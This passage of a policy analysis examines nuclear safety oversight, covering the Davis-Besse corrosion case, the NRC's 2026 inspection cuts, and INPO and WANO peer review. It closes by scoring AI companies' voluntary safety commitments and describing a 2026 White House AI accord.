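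FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refueling, which would start on March 31, 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December and sent it to the commissioners on November 21. Eight days later the director of the NRC's reactor office accepted a compromise, and the NRC never issued the order. The plant could run until February 16 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions, such as assigning an additional control room operator.

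The company shut the plant as agreed. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles, about what NRC staff had predicted. On March 7 they discovered a cavity in the head the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the carbon steel to a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick, which was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

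The NRC estimated in 2004 that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months past February 16, 2002, but warned that these figures were very uncertain. At the low end, the head would have failed about two weeks after the refueling date that FirstEnergy wanted. The prospect of an order had brought the inspection forward by six weeks, which may have mattered a good deal.

The NRC kept the plant closed until March 2004, while FirstEnergy bought a new head and replaced the plant's management. The shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement power. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a federal criminal case over false statements to the agency. Together these penalties came to about 5 percent of the cost of the shutdown and repairs.

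### What investigators found

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general reported on the delay. Meserve (2003) replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. They partly accepted one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

| Inspector general's finding | Commissioners' answer |
|---|---|
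| The staff allowed the delay largely to spare the company money | The staff had first agreed unanimously that a short delay raised no significant safety concern |
| The December 31 deadline had no scientific basis, and the staff could not defend it | The bulletin allowed companies to justify a later date |
| The NRC appeared to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant | An order does not require such proof |
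| The director of the reactor office said he never meant to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis | No senior official remembered him raising such doubts, and the NRC would have issued the order if the company had not justified waiting |
| The staff did not fully understand the company's precautions or record the reasons for the decision | The staff should have recorded its reasons sooner, but it quickly cleared up the one misunderstanding |

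If the inspector general was right about the director, the order was partly a bluff, although it still got FirstEnergy to move its shutdown date. The commissioners' best defense was that the staff had predicted the nozzle cracks correctly and knew nothing about the corrosion. That is a fair answer to the charge of recklessness, but it also means the staff judged the risk of waiting without knowing about the plant's most serious problem.

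GAO also criticized how the NRC made the decision. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff used guidance meant for evaluating license changes. GAO's consultants found that the staff's risk estimate was too low and did not account for uncertainty. Even that estimate was higher than the risk the NRC generally accepts.

An NRC task force on the lessons of Davis-Besse made 51 recommendations in September 2002, mainly about inspection, communication with the industry and noticing new technical problems. When GAO reported in 2004, the NRC had finished fewer than half of the actions it had planned in response. INPO looks for early signs of decline at plants, but the NRC rejected GAO's advice to develop a way of spotting them because it thought this would draw it into managing plants.

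The public record does not show what INPO told FirstEnergy during the years of corrosion. The INPO evaluation that Public Citizen obtained dates from January 1993, which is too early to answer the question. If INPO's teams missed the acid, their reviews were a poor substitute for federal inspection in this case. If they warned the company and it did nothing, neither INPO's influence nor the threat from the NRC was enough to make it act.

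### Whether the new process was to blame

Critics can cite several facts about Davis-Besse against risk-informed oversight, in which the NRC concentrates on the problems most likely to cause an accident. The staff used a risk estimate to justify the delay. The inspector general thought the company's costs had also influenced the decision, and linked this to the NRC's official goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden. From 2000, inspection reports could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, and GAO found that the later reports did not mention the leakage. Davis-Besse received only green ratings under the new process until workers found the cavity.

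But the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, so it began under the old process, when inspectors had more freedom to write about small problems. In 1999 they reported the rust and the clogged filters, but called them a "distraction to plant personnel". The NRC also rated FirstEnergy as a good performer under the old process. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and concentrating on plants with known problems. It had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year from June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000.

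The new process therefore made the warning signs at Davis-Besse less visible. It also made the NRC's good opinion of the plant harder to correct, because that opinion led the agency to inspect less. But the new process did not cause the NRC to miss the corrosion, and the old process had been slow at Millstone too.

### What the 38 percent covers

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce the baseline inspection program. The staff's plan would cut direct inspection by 38 percent, the largest change since the Reactor Oversight Process began, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). That figure is an annual average per site, based on a site with two pressurized water reactors.

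| Area of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, problem solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

The 38 percent cut combines three sets of changes. In July 2025 the NRC told its inspectors to check the minimum number of samples each procedure allows instead of an average number. The March vote then reduced or merged many procedures, and a separate proposal covered security. Morgan Lewis describes the 38 percent as a cut in safety inspection alone, but King's total includes security. The figure excludes the extra inspections a plant receives after something goes wrong.

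The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose one every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They also kept a team inspection of how well each company finds and fixes its own problems, which the staff had wanted to drop from the regular program. Engineering inspection will average about 58 hours a year and the team inspection 35, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. With those figures in the table, the total falls to about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 percent.

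King compares today's roughly 2,000 inspection hours with 2,165 in 2000, which suggests that inspection has hardly changed. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls this somewhat misleading because the hours peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The proposed total is about half that peak.

### The NRC's reasons and safeguards

The NRC's main argument is that plants have improved much more than inspection has shrunk. King's paper compares several measures:

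- Events that significantly raised the risk of damage to a reactor core fell by about 60 percent over 25 years.
- Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their yearly number in the process's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings worse than green have averaged about 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

The fall in findings partly reflects a change in how the NRC grades security problems, but the other two measures depend little on an inspector's judgment. Together they are good evidence that plants perform better, though weaker evidence that plants need less inspection, because all the improvement took place under the fuller inspection program.

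The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, credits INPO with part of this improvement. He told Camacho that today's levels of safety are "possible because of what INPO does". At the March 2026 conference, he said the performance of the companies and INPO gave him confidence in the changes to the NRC's programs, according to the NRC transcript. INPO's success was therefore part of his case for reducing inspection. Crowell, who also voted for the staff's plan with changes, wrote that INPO's work should complement the NRC's inspections, not replace them.

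The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* and the staff paper list the agency's safeguards. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, the program still covers every subject of inspection, and companies must still correct every violation. The staff will assess the changes by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

Some of the changes nevertheless affect the kind of evidence that the NRC misread at Davis-Besse. Inspectors will spend fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion. A problem will generally count as minor unless it has had an actual effect, such as putting safety equipment out of service, even if it could affect the plant's future reliability. A small, unexplained leak might therefore stay out of the public reports until it did damage. King acknowledges in the paper that the NRC may discover declining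 performance later than before. The paper also mentions a formal dissent about the new threshold, and its sign-off sheet shows that the official for Region III, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur.

Wright took a more favorable view of the threshold in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, writing that telling companies about minor problems without documenting them "fosters a culture of voluntary compliance". This resembles the theorists' point that threats can crowd out willing effort. His claim may well be true of companies that want to comply, but less true of those that act mainly to avoid having problems documented.

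The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed an industry proposal to replace the NRC's engineering inspections with companies' own reviews, citing cases that showed what outside engineers can contribute. In one case, workers at Indian Point in New York recorded in 2016 that a leak in a cooling-water pipe had grown from an eighth of a gallon a minute to 8 gallons, and the plant's staff dismissed the increase as insignificant. The leak later reached 20 gallons a minute and flooded the room. The plant's owner then relied on a pump to keep the room dry, but NRC inspectors pointed out that the pump would have no power in an accident. The group's argument is weaker against INPO, whose teams also come from outside the plant.

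### Executive Order 14300 and the NRC's staff

The NRC also had orders to reduce inspection. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to identify improvements to its oversight. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a reorganization, deadlines for reactor reviews and a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations (Camacho 2026, *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*). Section 5(g) of the order directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The better performance of plants is a reason for the cut, but we can't tell whether the NRC would have cut as much without the order.

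In early 2026 the commissioners also made it harder for a plant to reach the later columns of the Action Matrix. Morgan Lewis reports that several white results no longer move a plant from the second column to the third, and that a white finding no longer counts in the matrix if the company discovered the problem itself. The second change rewards companies for looking for their own faults, including faults that INPO might point out. But both changes give a company whose plant has moderate problems less reason to expect a stronger federal response.

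The NRC is moving resources from inspecting existing plants to licensing new ones. Crowell recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticized the agency for neglecting operating plants in favor of licensing. He also wrote of "historically high attrition" among the NRC's staff. Seven resident inspector offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, although the NRC said this was an improvement on earlier years. Nieh told the March conference that the agency was hiring.

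Congress is divided about the changes. At a May 2026 hearing, one senator welcomed the staff and money saved by the reduced program, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026). That September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that fund the NRC, sent Nieh 17 questions about the executive order. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make room for this work, and what decline in safety would lead it to restore a requirement. Appropriators had pressed the NRC to regulate less in 1998, but Murray and Kaptur worried that it was now going too far. As members of the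 minority, they could do little to stop it.

### Whether INPO's success can weaken the threat behind it

INPO may help to weaken the threat of federal regulation that supports its authority. If utilities improve because of pressure from INPO and fear of the NRC, the NRC sees fewer problems and inspects less. Utilities then have less to fear, and INPO has less support when it asks them for something expensive. The NRC has already reduced its oversight once because of INPO, when it cut its special team inspections in 1982. US plants as a whole kept improving, although Peach Bottom and Millstone got worse.

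The 2026 reduction rewards the whole industry for good performance, but it gives an individual plant little reason to follow INPO's advice, because the baseline inspection program shrinks at every site, including those with poor INPO grades. A cut that depended partly on a plant's own record would give managers a stronger incentive. But if the NRC based that cut on INPO's grades, plant staff might speak less openly to INPO's teams.

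When inspectors spend fewer hours at a plant, a hidden fault also has more time to grow. Suppose inspectors have a 40 percent chance each year of noticing a particular fault, and a 38 percent cut in hours lowers this chance to 25 percent. The chance that the fault goes unnoticed for three years would rise from 22 to 42 percent. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the NRC tried to remove the inspections that found the least. But some inspections exist to catch rare, serious faults, and these may still be useful after years of finding nothing.

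The threat of federal regulation will not disappear, because the NRC keeps its legal powers, and an outage like the one at Davis-Besse would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Executives who remember that case have a reason to deal with problems early, even if inspectors spend fewer hours on site. Insurers and other utilities will also keep pressing weak plants to improve. INPO could make up for some of the lost inspection if it shared what it saw with the NRC.

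Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, wrote that the changes would mean "greater reliance on licensees" to find and correct their own problems. He feared that the changes could make oversight reactive, and he asked the staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO. The commissioners agreed that the staff should do this review, but only after the assessment due in December 2028. The acid at Davis-Besse went undetected for at least four years, which is longer than the period of less than three years between the vote and the assessment.

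## A comparison across countries: why WANO has less leverage than INPO

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) reviews plants in more than 30 countries, using methods similar to INPO's. Some of those countries have regulators with little independence or power. If INPO's authority comes partly from the NRC, WANO's reviews should carry less weight where the regulator is weak.

### How WANO works

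The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to WANO much as Three Mile Island had led to INPO. A little over a year later, executives from 29 countries met in Paris and agreed that they needed an international safety organization. WANO held its inaugural meeting in Moscow in 1989. Zack Pate, who had run INPO and was then WANO's chairman, gave this history to the NRC in *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002).

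WANO has regional centers in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and an office in London that coordinates them. A fifth center is being set up in Shanghai, according to INPO's *Our History*. Operators often choose a center based on where their reactor technology comes from. Romania, for example, joined the Atlanta center because its plant uses Canadian technology. The Atlanta center shares a building with INPO. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, WANO is not a regulator and has no direct association with governments.

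WANO began peer reviews with two pilots in each region in 1992 and 1993. By 2000, 62 percent of the world's plants had hosted one. WANO's goal was to review every member at least once every six years. A review started at the plant's request, and WANO regarded the station manager as its customer, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003).

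On the team that reviewed the Loviisa plant in Finland, for example, nine or ten of the roughly 16 members came from the Moscow region and spoke Russian with the operators, while others came from western Europe, Atlanta and Tokyo. The team wrote its final report in English.

### What WANO could do to a member that ignored it

WANO had few ways to press a reluctant member in 2002. It graded a plant only on request, and about a quarter of the countries requested grades. It shared the results only with its members. A plant could show its report to its own regulator, and Pate thought many or most did. The NRC, by contrast, expected its inspectors to read INPO's evaluations. Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, recalled someone at INPO advising him to believe whichever organization, INPO or the NRC, rated a plant worse.

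McGaffigan asked Pate whether WANO might ever do what INPO did around 1998, when it sent a letter to the board of Commonwealth Edison, the Illinois utility with several plants on the NRC's watch list. McGaffigan thought the letter had a profound effect, although the watch lists "hadn't really gotten their attention". If he was right, INPO influenced the company more than the NRC did. But the company had been under NRC pressure for a decade by then, and Pate remembered no abrupt change, only that INPO had pushed harder.

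WANO went beyond its confidentiality policy once during Pate's chairmanship, after a review team found serious problems at Chernobyl's Unit 3. Its board asked the operator to send the IAEA a summary of the team's report and informed G-7 safety officials. US Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements. In this extreme case WANO turned to governments for help, which supports the idea that peer review sometimes needs state power behind it. But the pressure was diplomatic and came from abroad, not from Ukraine's own regulator.

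Pate also told the commissioners that regulators in some countries, which he would not name, lacked independence or authority. A manager in such a country risks little by neglecting a WANO finding, because the regulator is unlikely to cite the plant or keep it closed over the underlying problem.

Even a regulator with legal authority may be unable to shut down a plant if the country needs its power. Armenia depended on a single reactor and had brownouts whenever it stopped, so a threat to close it would have been hard to believe. Pate visited the plant expecting its staff to keep it running at all costs. He left thinking they were more careful than most, because they knew how much the country needed them. His account is weak evidence, since he was a guest on a short visit, but it suggests that operators can take safety seriously without a credible threat of closure.

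### Japan's reviewers before 2011

Japan is the best-documented case of peer review under a compliant regulator. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the plants, but it was part of the economy ministry, METI, which promoted nuclear power.

The industry also had its own review body. After an accident at a uranium fuel factory killed two workers in 1999, 36 companies formed the Nuclear Safety Network, which conducted peer reviews. In 2005 the industry set up the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), which absorbed the network and also wrote standards. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, attributes this step partly to new safety regulations and to the public's loss of trust after TEPCO hid problems at its reactors. JANTI, like INPO, therefore began while its industry was under pressure.

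TEPCO's 2013 reform plan counts the outside reviews of its sites before the 2011 accident, excluding follow-up visits.

| Site | WANO | JANTI | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fukushima Daini | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Head office | 1 | Not listed | Not listed |

Fukushima Daiichi had four reviews in all. INPO usually visits every two years, so a US plant would have had about nine reviews between WANO's first pilot reviews in 1992 and the accident.

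The reviewers found weaknesses mainly in operations, maintenance and radiation control, and TEPCO reports that it acted on all of them. But the plan suggests that staff may not have taken the reviews seriously. Employees felt that follow-up inspections interfered with their normal work, so they concentrated on avoiding findings. When they received a finding, they dealt with it neatly but did not look for its causes.

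This evidence only partly supports the claim about INPO. TEPCO responded to WANO's findings despite having a lenient regulator, though only superficially. The company also wrote the plan when it badly needed to show contrition, so it may have judged its staff harshly. Millstone showed that a strong regulator does not guarantee a better response.

None of the findings TEPCO describes concerned a tsunami. According to INPO (2012), the plants were in good condition on the morning of the accident and their equipment was well maintained. WANO's teams examined how people ran a plant, and Pate had said in 2002 that they looked only minimally at the assumptions behind its design. The disaster therefore exposed a gap in what WANO reviewed more than a lack of leverage. TEPCO had a warning of its own in 1991, when leaking seawater disabled an emergency generator at Unit 1.

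### What the inquiries concluded about Japan's regulator

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission that interviewed 1,167 people. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The findings in National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) include several cases in which NISA could have required protection but did not:

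- From 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA gave the company no specific instructions.
- NISA told operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.
- NISA left operators to strengthen their plants against earthquakes in their own time. TEPCO had done none of the required work on Units 1 to 3 by March 2011.
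- NISA did not pass on measures that the United States had ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission thought these might have prevented the accident.

TEPCO fought new rules through the power companies' federation because it feared they would interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators, in the Diet commission's words, let operators apply regulations "on a voluntary basis". The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) cited the Diet commission's judgment that TEPCO had great influence over the agencies but left them accountable for safety. Under these conditions, the company neglected expensive protection. For example, it never moved the emergency power equipment at Fukushima Daiichi's older units into separate locations, apparently because many of its staff thought the work too costly.

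NISA could still punish a company severely. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had improperly handled inspection records and tampered with a leak test of a reactor's containment vessel at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA suspended that reactor's operation for a year, and TEPCO's president and five other executives resigned. By April 15, 2003, every TEPCO reactor was shut down while the company repeated its leak inspections. A company thus risked a plant shutdown if it was caught deceiving the regulator, but ran little such risk if it merely failed to prepare for a rare disaster.

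Strict regulation may even have encouraged the deception. Whenever a company found cracks in certain reactor parts, regulators demanded repairs that restored the original design performance, which meant a long shutdown. TEPCO lists this among the underlying reasons for the cover-ups. Eaton and Engers had warned that threats can encourage deception.

The Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, put more weight on Japanese culture, including obedience and a reluctance to question authority. If he was right, peer reviewers would have struggled to get frank answers even under a strong regulator. But the commission's recommendations deal mostly with institutions, and culture alone does not explain why TEPCO lobbied so hard against particular rules.

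### WANO's reforms

WANO's members unanimously approved reforms in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011. WANO said the Fukushima accident "was not a failure of WANO" but acknowledged gaps in areas such as emergency preparedness and severe accidents, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, however, managing director Felgate (2012) included "Did WANO fail?" among the discussion questions for a summer class.

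The reforms brought WANO's methods closer to INPO's.

| | WANO in 2002 | WANO after the reforms | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of each plant | At least every six years, as a goal | Every four years, with a follow-up after two | About every two years, alternating with WANO reviews |
| Overall grade | On request | Part of every plant review | Every site |
| Who learns the results | WANO members, and the regulator if the plant agrees | Still confidential, though chief executives compare performance | Chief executives and NRC inspectors |

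The grade shows how safe each plant is relative to others, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on*. WANO also reviews each company's head office every six years. WANO planned to expand from 170 staff in 2011 to nearly 400. It now checks how well plants manage the design features that keep them safe, but it still does not evaluate the design itself, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). In principle, a plant whose sea wall is too low could still get a good review.

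WANO gained fewer new ways to punish a member. A month after the accident, its chairman, Laurent Stricker, proposed ending WANO's duty of confidentiality to operators that failed to make progress on the problems it had flagged (Physics Today, *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform*, 2011). *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) mentions "sanctions to apply for non-compliance", but no sanction appears among the twelve main changes that Felgate listed in 2012, or among the members' obligations in *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (Stricker, 2012). Those obligations include hosting reviews, sending the chief executive to the exit meeting, and accepting other chief executives' views on the need to improve. In 2013 Stricker's successor, Jacques Regaldo, rejected a call to publish the reviews, arguing that people speak differently in public.

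Some evidence suggests that members became more cooperative. Regaldo told Nuclear Engineering International that some reactors had never reported an event to WANO, but that no such "silent units" remained. Reporting an event is easy, however, so a better test would be whether members had become quicker to fix expensive problems.

A blackout at the Kori plant in South Korea showed that a company's support for WANO might mean little at one of its plants. In February 2012, four months after the vote, Kori's Unit 1 lost all alternating-current power for 12 minutes and cooling for 19. The station manager hid this from the regulator and from the head office of his company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power. One of the company's executives had served on the commission that designed WANO's reforms. The reforms had barely begun, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they later worked.

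### Japan's new regulator and industry body

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside METI. Reactors that had shut after the accident needed the new agency's approval to restart, so it could put pressure on companies much as the NRC had at Millstone and Davis-Besse. It used this power in 2021, when it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of security failings. The ban blocked a restart until the agency lifted it in December 2023.

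The industry replaced JANTI with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) in late 2012. WANO's *Peer Review* describes talks with JANSI and others about which of their reviews could count as equivalent to WANO's own. WANO also offered special reviews to Japanese companies preparing to restart reactors. A company waiting for a regulator's permission has a reason to invite reviewers who might find its faults before the regulator does.

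Japan got a new regulator and a new industry body within about two years of the accident, while WANO was changing its own program. Every Japanese utility had also seen the harm neglect could cause. Even a clear improvement in how companies responded to WANO therefore could not be attributed to any one institution.

### Britain and Canada

The case of British Energy, which supplied a fifth of Britain's electricity, suggests that a strong regulator isn't enough to make companies act on peer reviews. The British regulator carried out an extensive audit of the company in 1999. Two years later, in July 2001, British Energy invited WANO's first review of a company's head office. Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough* reports that WANO's team found "just about everything" needed improvement. When the team returned in June 2003, progress was "unacceptably slow".

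The company was close to insolvency, which may explain much of the delay. It later brought in outside help and appointed four people with nuclear experience to its board. A regulator would also have had difficulty enforcing many of WANO's criticisms, such as those about unclear lines of authority and poor use of lessons from other plants.

Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility owned by the province, acted drastically on a review in the 1990s. The review covered all its nuclear plants, and the company then shut several of them for long periods. Wahlström and colleagues attribute the shutdowns to the review and don't mention a regulator's order. It was not one of WANO's regular reviews, and the full text became public, so the company may have felt pressure that a confidential report would not have created. WANO had influence in Canada too. An executive of Ontario Power Generation later called WANO's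 role in improving the Pickering plant "pivotal", though he said so at WANO's own conference.

France is a less useful test case because its national utility, EDF, ran internal reviews, which WANO counted toward its goals. The British and Canadian cases together suggest that the regulator's strength is a poor guide to how fast a company will respond. Money, publicity and the company's managers also matter.

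### Other reasons WANO may have less leverage

The method of review can explain little of the difference in leverage between INPO and WANO. About one in four evaluations of US plants in 2002 was a WANO peer review, and Pate said WANO's approach differed only slightly from INPO's. A US plant that ignored WANO's reviewers still had to deal with INPO, its insurer and the NRC, any of which could give a WANO review more force in the US than elsewhere.

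Insurance is perhaps the most serious rival explanation, because a utility whose premiums rise after a bad INPO grade has a reason to improve even if its regulator does nothing. Ellis listed insurance rates and industry pressure among the ways INPO holds members accountable. Neither Felgate's list of WANO's reforms nor Stricker's list of obligations includes a link to insurance.

Peer pressure is also harder to create internationally. WANO had about 120 members in 2013 and holds its general meeting every two years, while the chief executives of INPO's members come from one country and meet every year. WANO now has chief executives compare performance at the general meeting, which "helps to apply peer pressure", according to World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*.

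Language and culture limit the help WANO can offer. INPO sends staff to struggling US plants and gets other utilities to do the same. Pate said WANO did little of this because each region had to find helpers who shared the plant's language and culture. A manager is more likely to welcome a critical review if assistance comes with it.

Ownership alone does not seem to explain how utilities respond to safety problems. Ontario Hydro belonged to a government and still shut several plants, while private ownership did not make TEPCO prepare for a tsunami or British Energy move quickly. State ownership could still weaken a regulator's threat, since a government that fines its own utility is partly moving money between its accounts, and it bears the loss if it closes the plant.

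Some WANO data suggest that peer pressure can work without a regulator like the NRC. WANO combines several performance measures into an index for each reactor. For the lowest-scoring quarter of the world's reactors, the index rose from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001, when reviews were voluntary and most countries did not ask for grades. Pate credited much of the progress to members seeing how they compared with others. But the index partly measures reliability, which companies had a financial reason to improve even without peer pressure. The companies also reported the data themselves, although Pate knew of no deliberate misreporting.

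Robert Willard, INPO's president, told the NRC's March 2026 conference that Atlanta was the highest performing of WANO's four regions, largely because of the US industry (NRC transcript). Willard is also vice chairman of the Atlanta center and represents the US industry in WANO, so he is not a neutral judge. Even if he is right, US plants differ from most others in their insurance, their long experience with INPO and their regulator. Atlanta's members outside the United States would make a better comparison, because they share a WANO center with US plants but answer to other regulators. However, WANO keeps their grades confidential.

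## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have made three main rounds of safety promises to governments: to President Joe Biden's White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to President Donald Trump in September 2026. No private body inspects every AI developer as INPO inspects every US nuclear plant, so the companies' record so far gives some idea of what they do when a government asks for safety measures but does not order them.

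### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Their promises included having testers attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), protecting their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

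The companies said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House added that it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe" (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Binding rules looked likely at the time, and Biden's executive order on AI imposed some that October. Trump later rescinded the order but left the commitments in place.

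In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not do so. People outside a company can check whether it has published a framework, but they can't easily tell whether the company follows it.

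### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own published material showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using evidence available by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

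The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple did worst, at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
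| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Red-team for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored more than two points out of three. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure must be right, because five companies with at most two points each could not raise the average above 21 percent.

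Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them, with an average score of 92 percent. But many got these points automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it to avoid helping a thief. Secrecy is a poorer explanation for the second-lowest score, 34 percent for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, because a company that offers a reward for finding flaws has to tell people about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment.

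Wang and colleagues also scored fairly generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done and reached broadly similar conclusions. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

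### What the scores suggest about motives

Companies kept the promises that helped them sell their products. Every company described its models' abilities, which also advertises them. Only one disclosed a program to catch dishonest employees, which customers see little of. Héritier and Eckert found that the market had a similar influence in the European plastics and paper industries.

All 16 companies made their commitments to the same White House, yet their scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent. The threat of regulation could help explain this spread, because it was probably greater for some companies than for others. Rules for frontier models would affect OpenAI far more than a company like Salesforce, which mostly sells business software. The companies with the most to fear from regulation scored highest, but they also had large safety teams and made the products that the commitments were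 about, which could explain their scores too.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports on safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or it may have attracted companies that were already doing what they promised. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing.

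A more basic problem is that nobody measured what the companies did before they signed. If OpenAI would have red-teamed its models anyway, the point it scored for doing so is not evidence that the promise changed its behavior, let alone that a threat of regulation did.

The study's cutoff also came three weeks before Trump returned to office, so all its evidence dates from a period when federal rules were in force or in prospect. Glachant's model predicts that companies will start breaking their promises when a law becomes less likely. Rescoring the same companies on the same 30 indicators would help test that prediction, although some practices may have changed for other reasons.

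### The accord of September 2026

The second Trump administration was less interested in binding rules. It removed Biden's AI policies, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order targeting state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls these laws an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime."

By the summer of 2026, advanced models had caused a series of security incidents. On August 4, the White House met AI companies to discuss a framework under which the government would review frontier models before their release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that participation would be voluntary and that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. Such reviews could let officials object to a dangerous model before its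 release, but the public would have no way to tell whether a company had followed the framework.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

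1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
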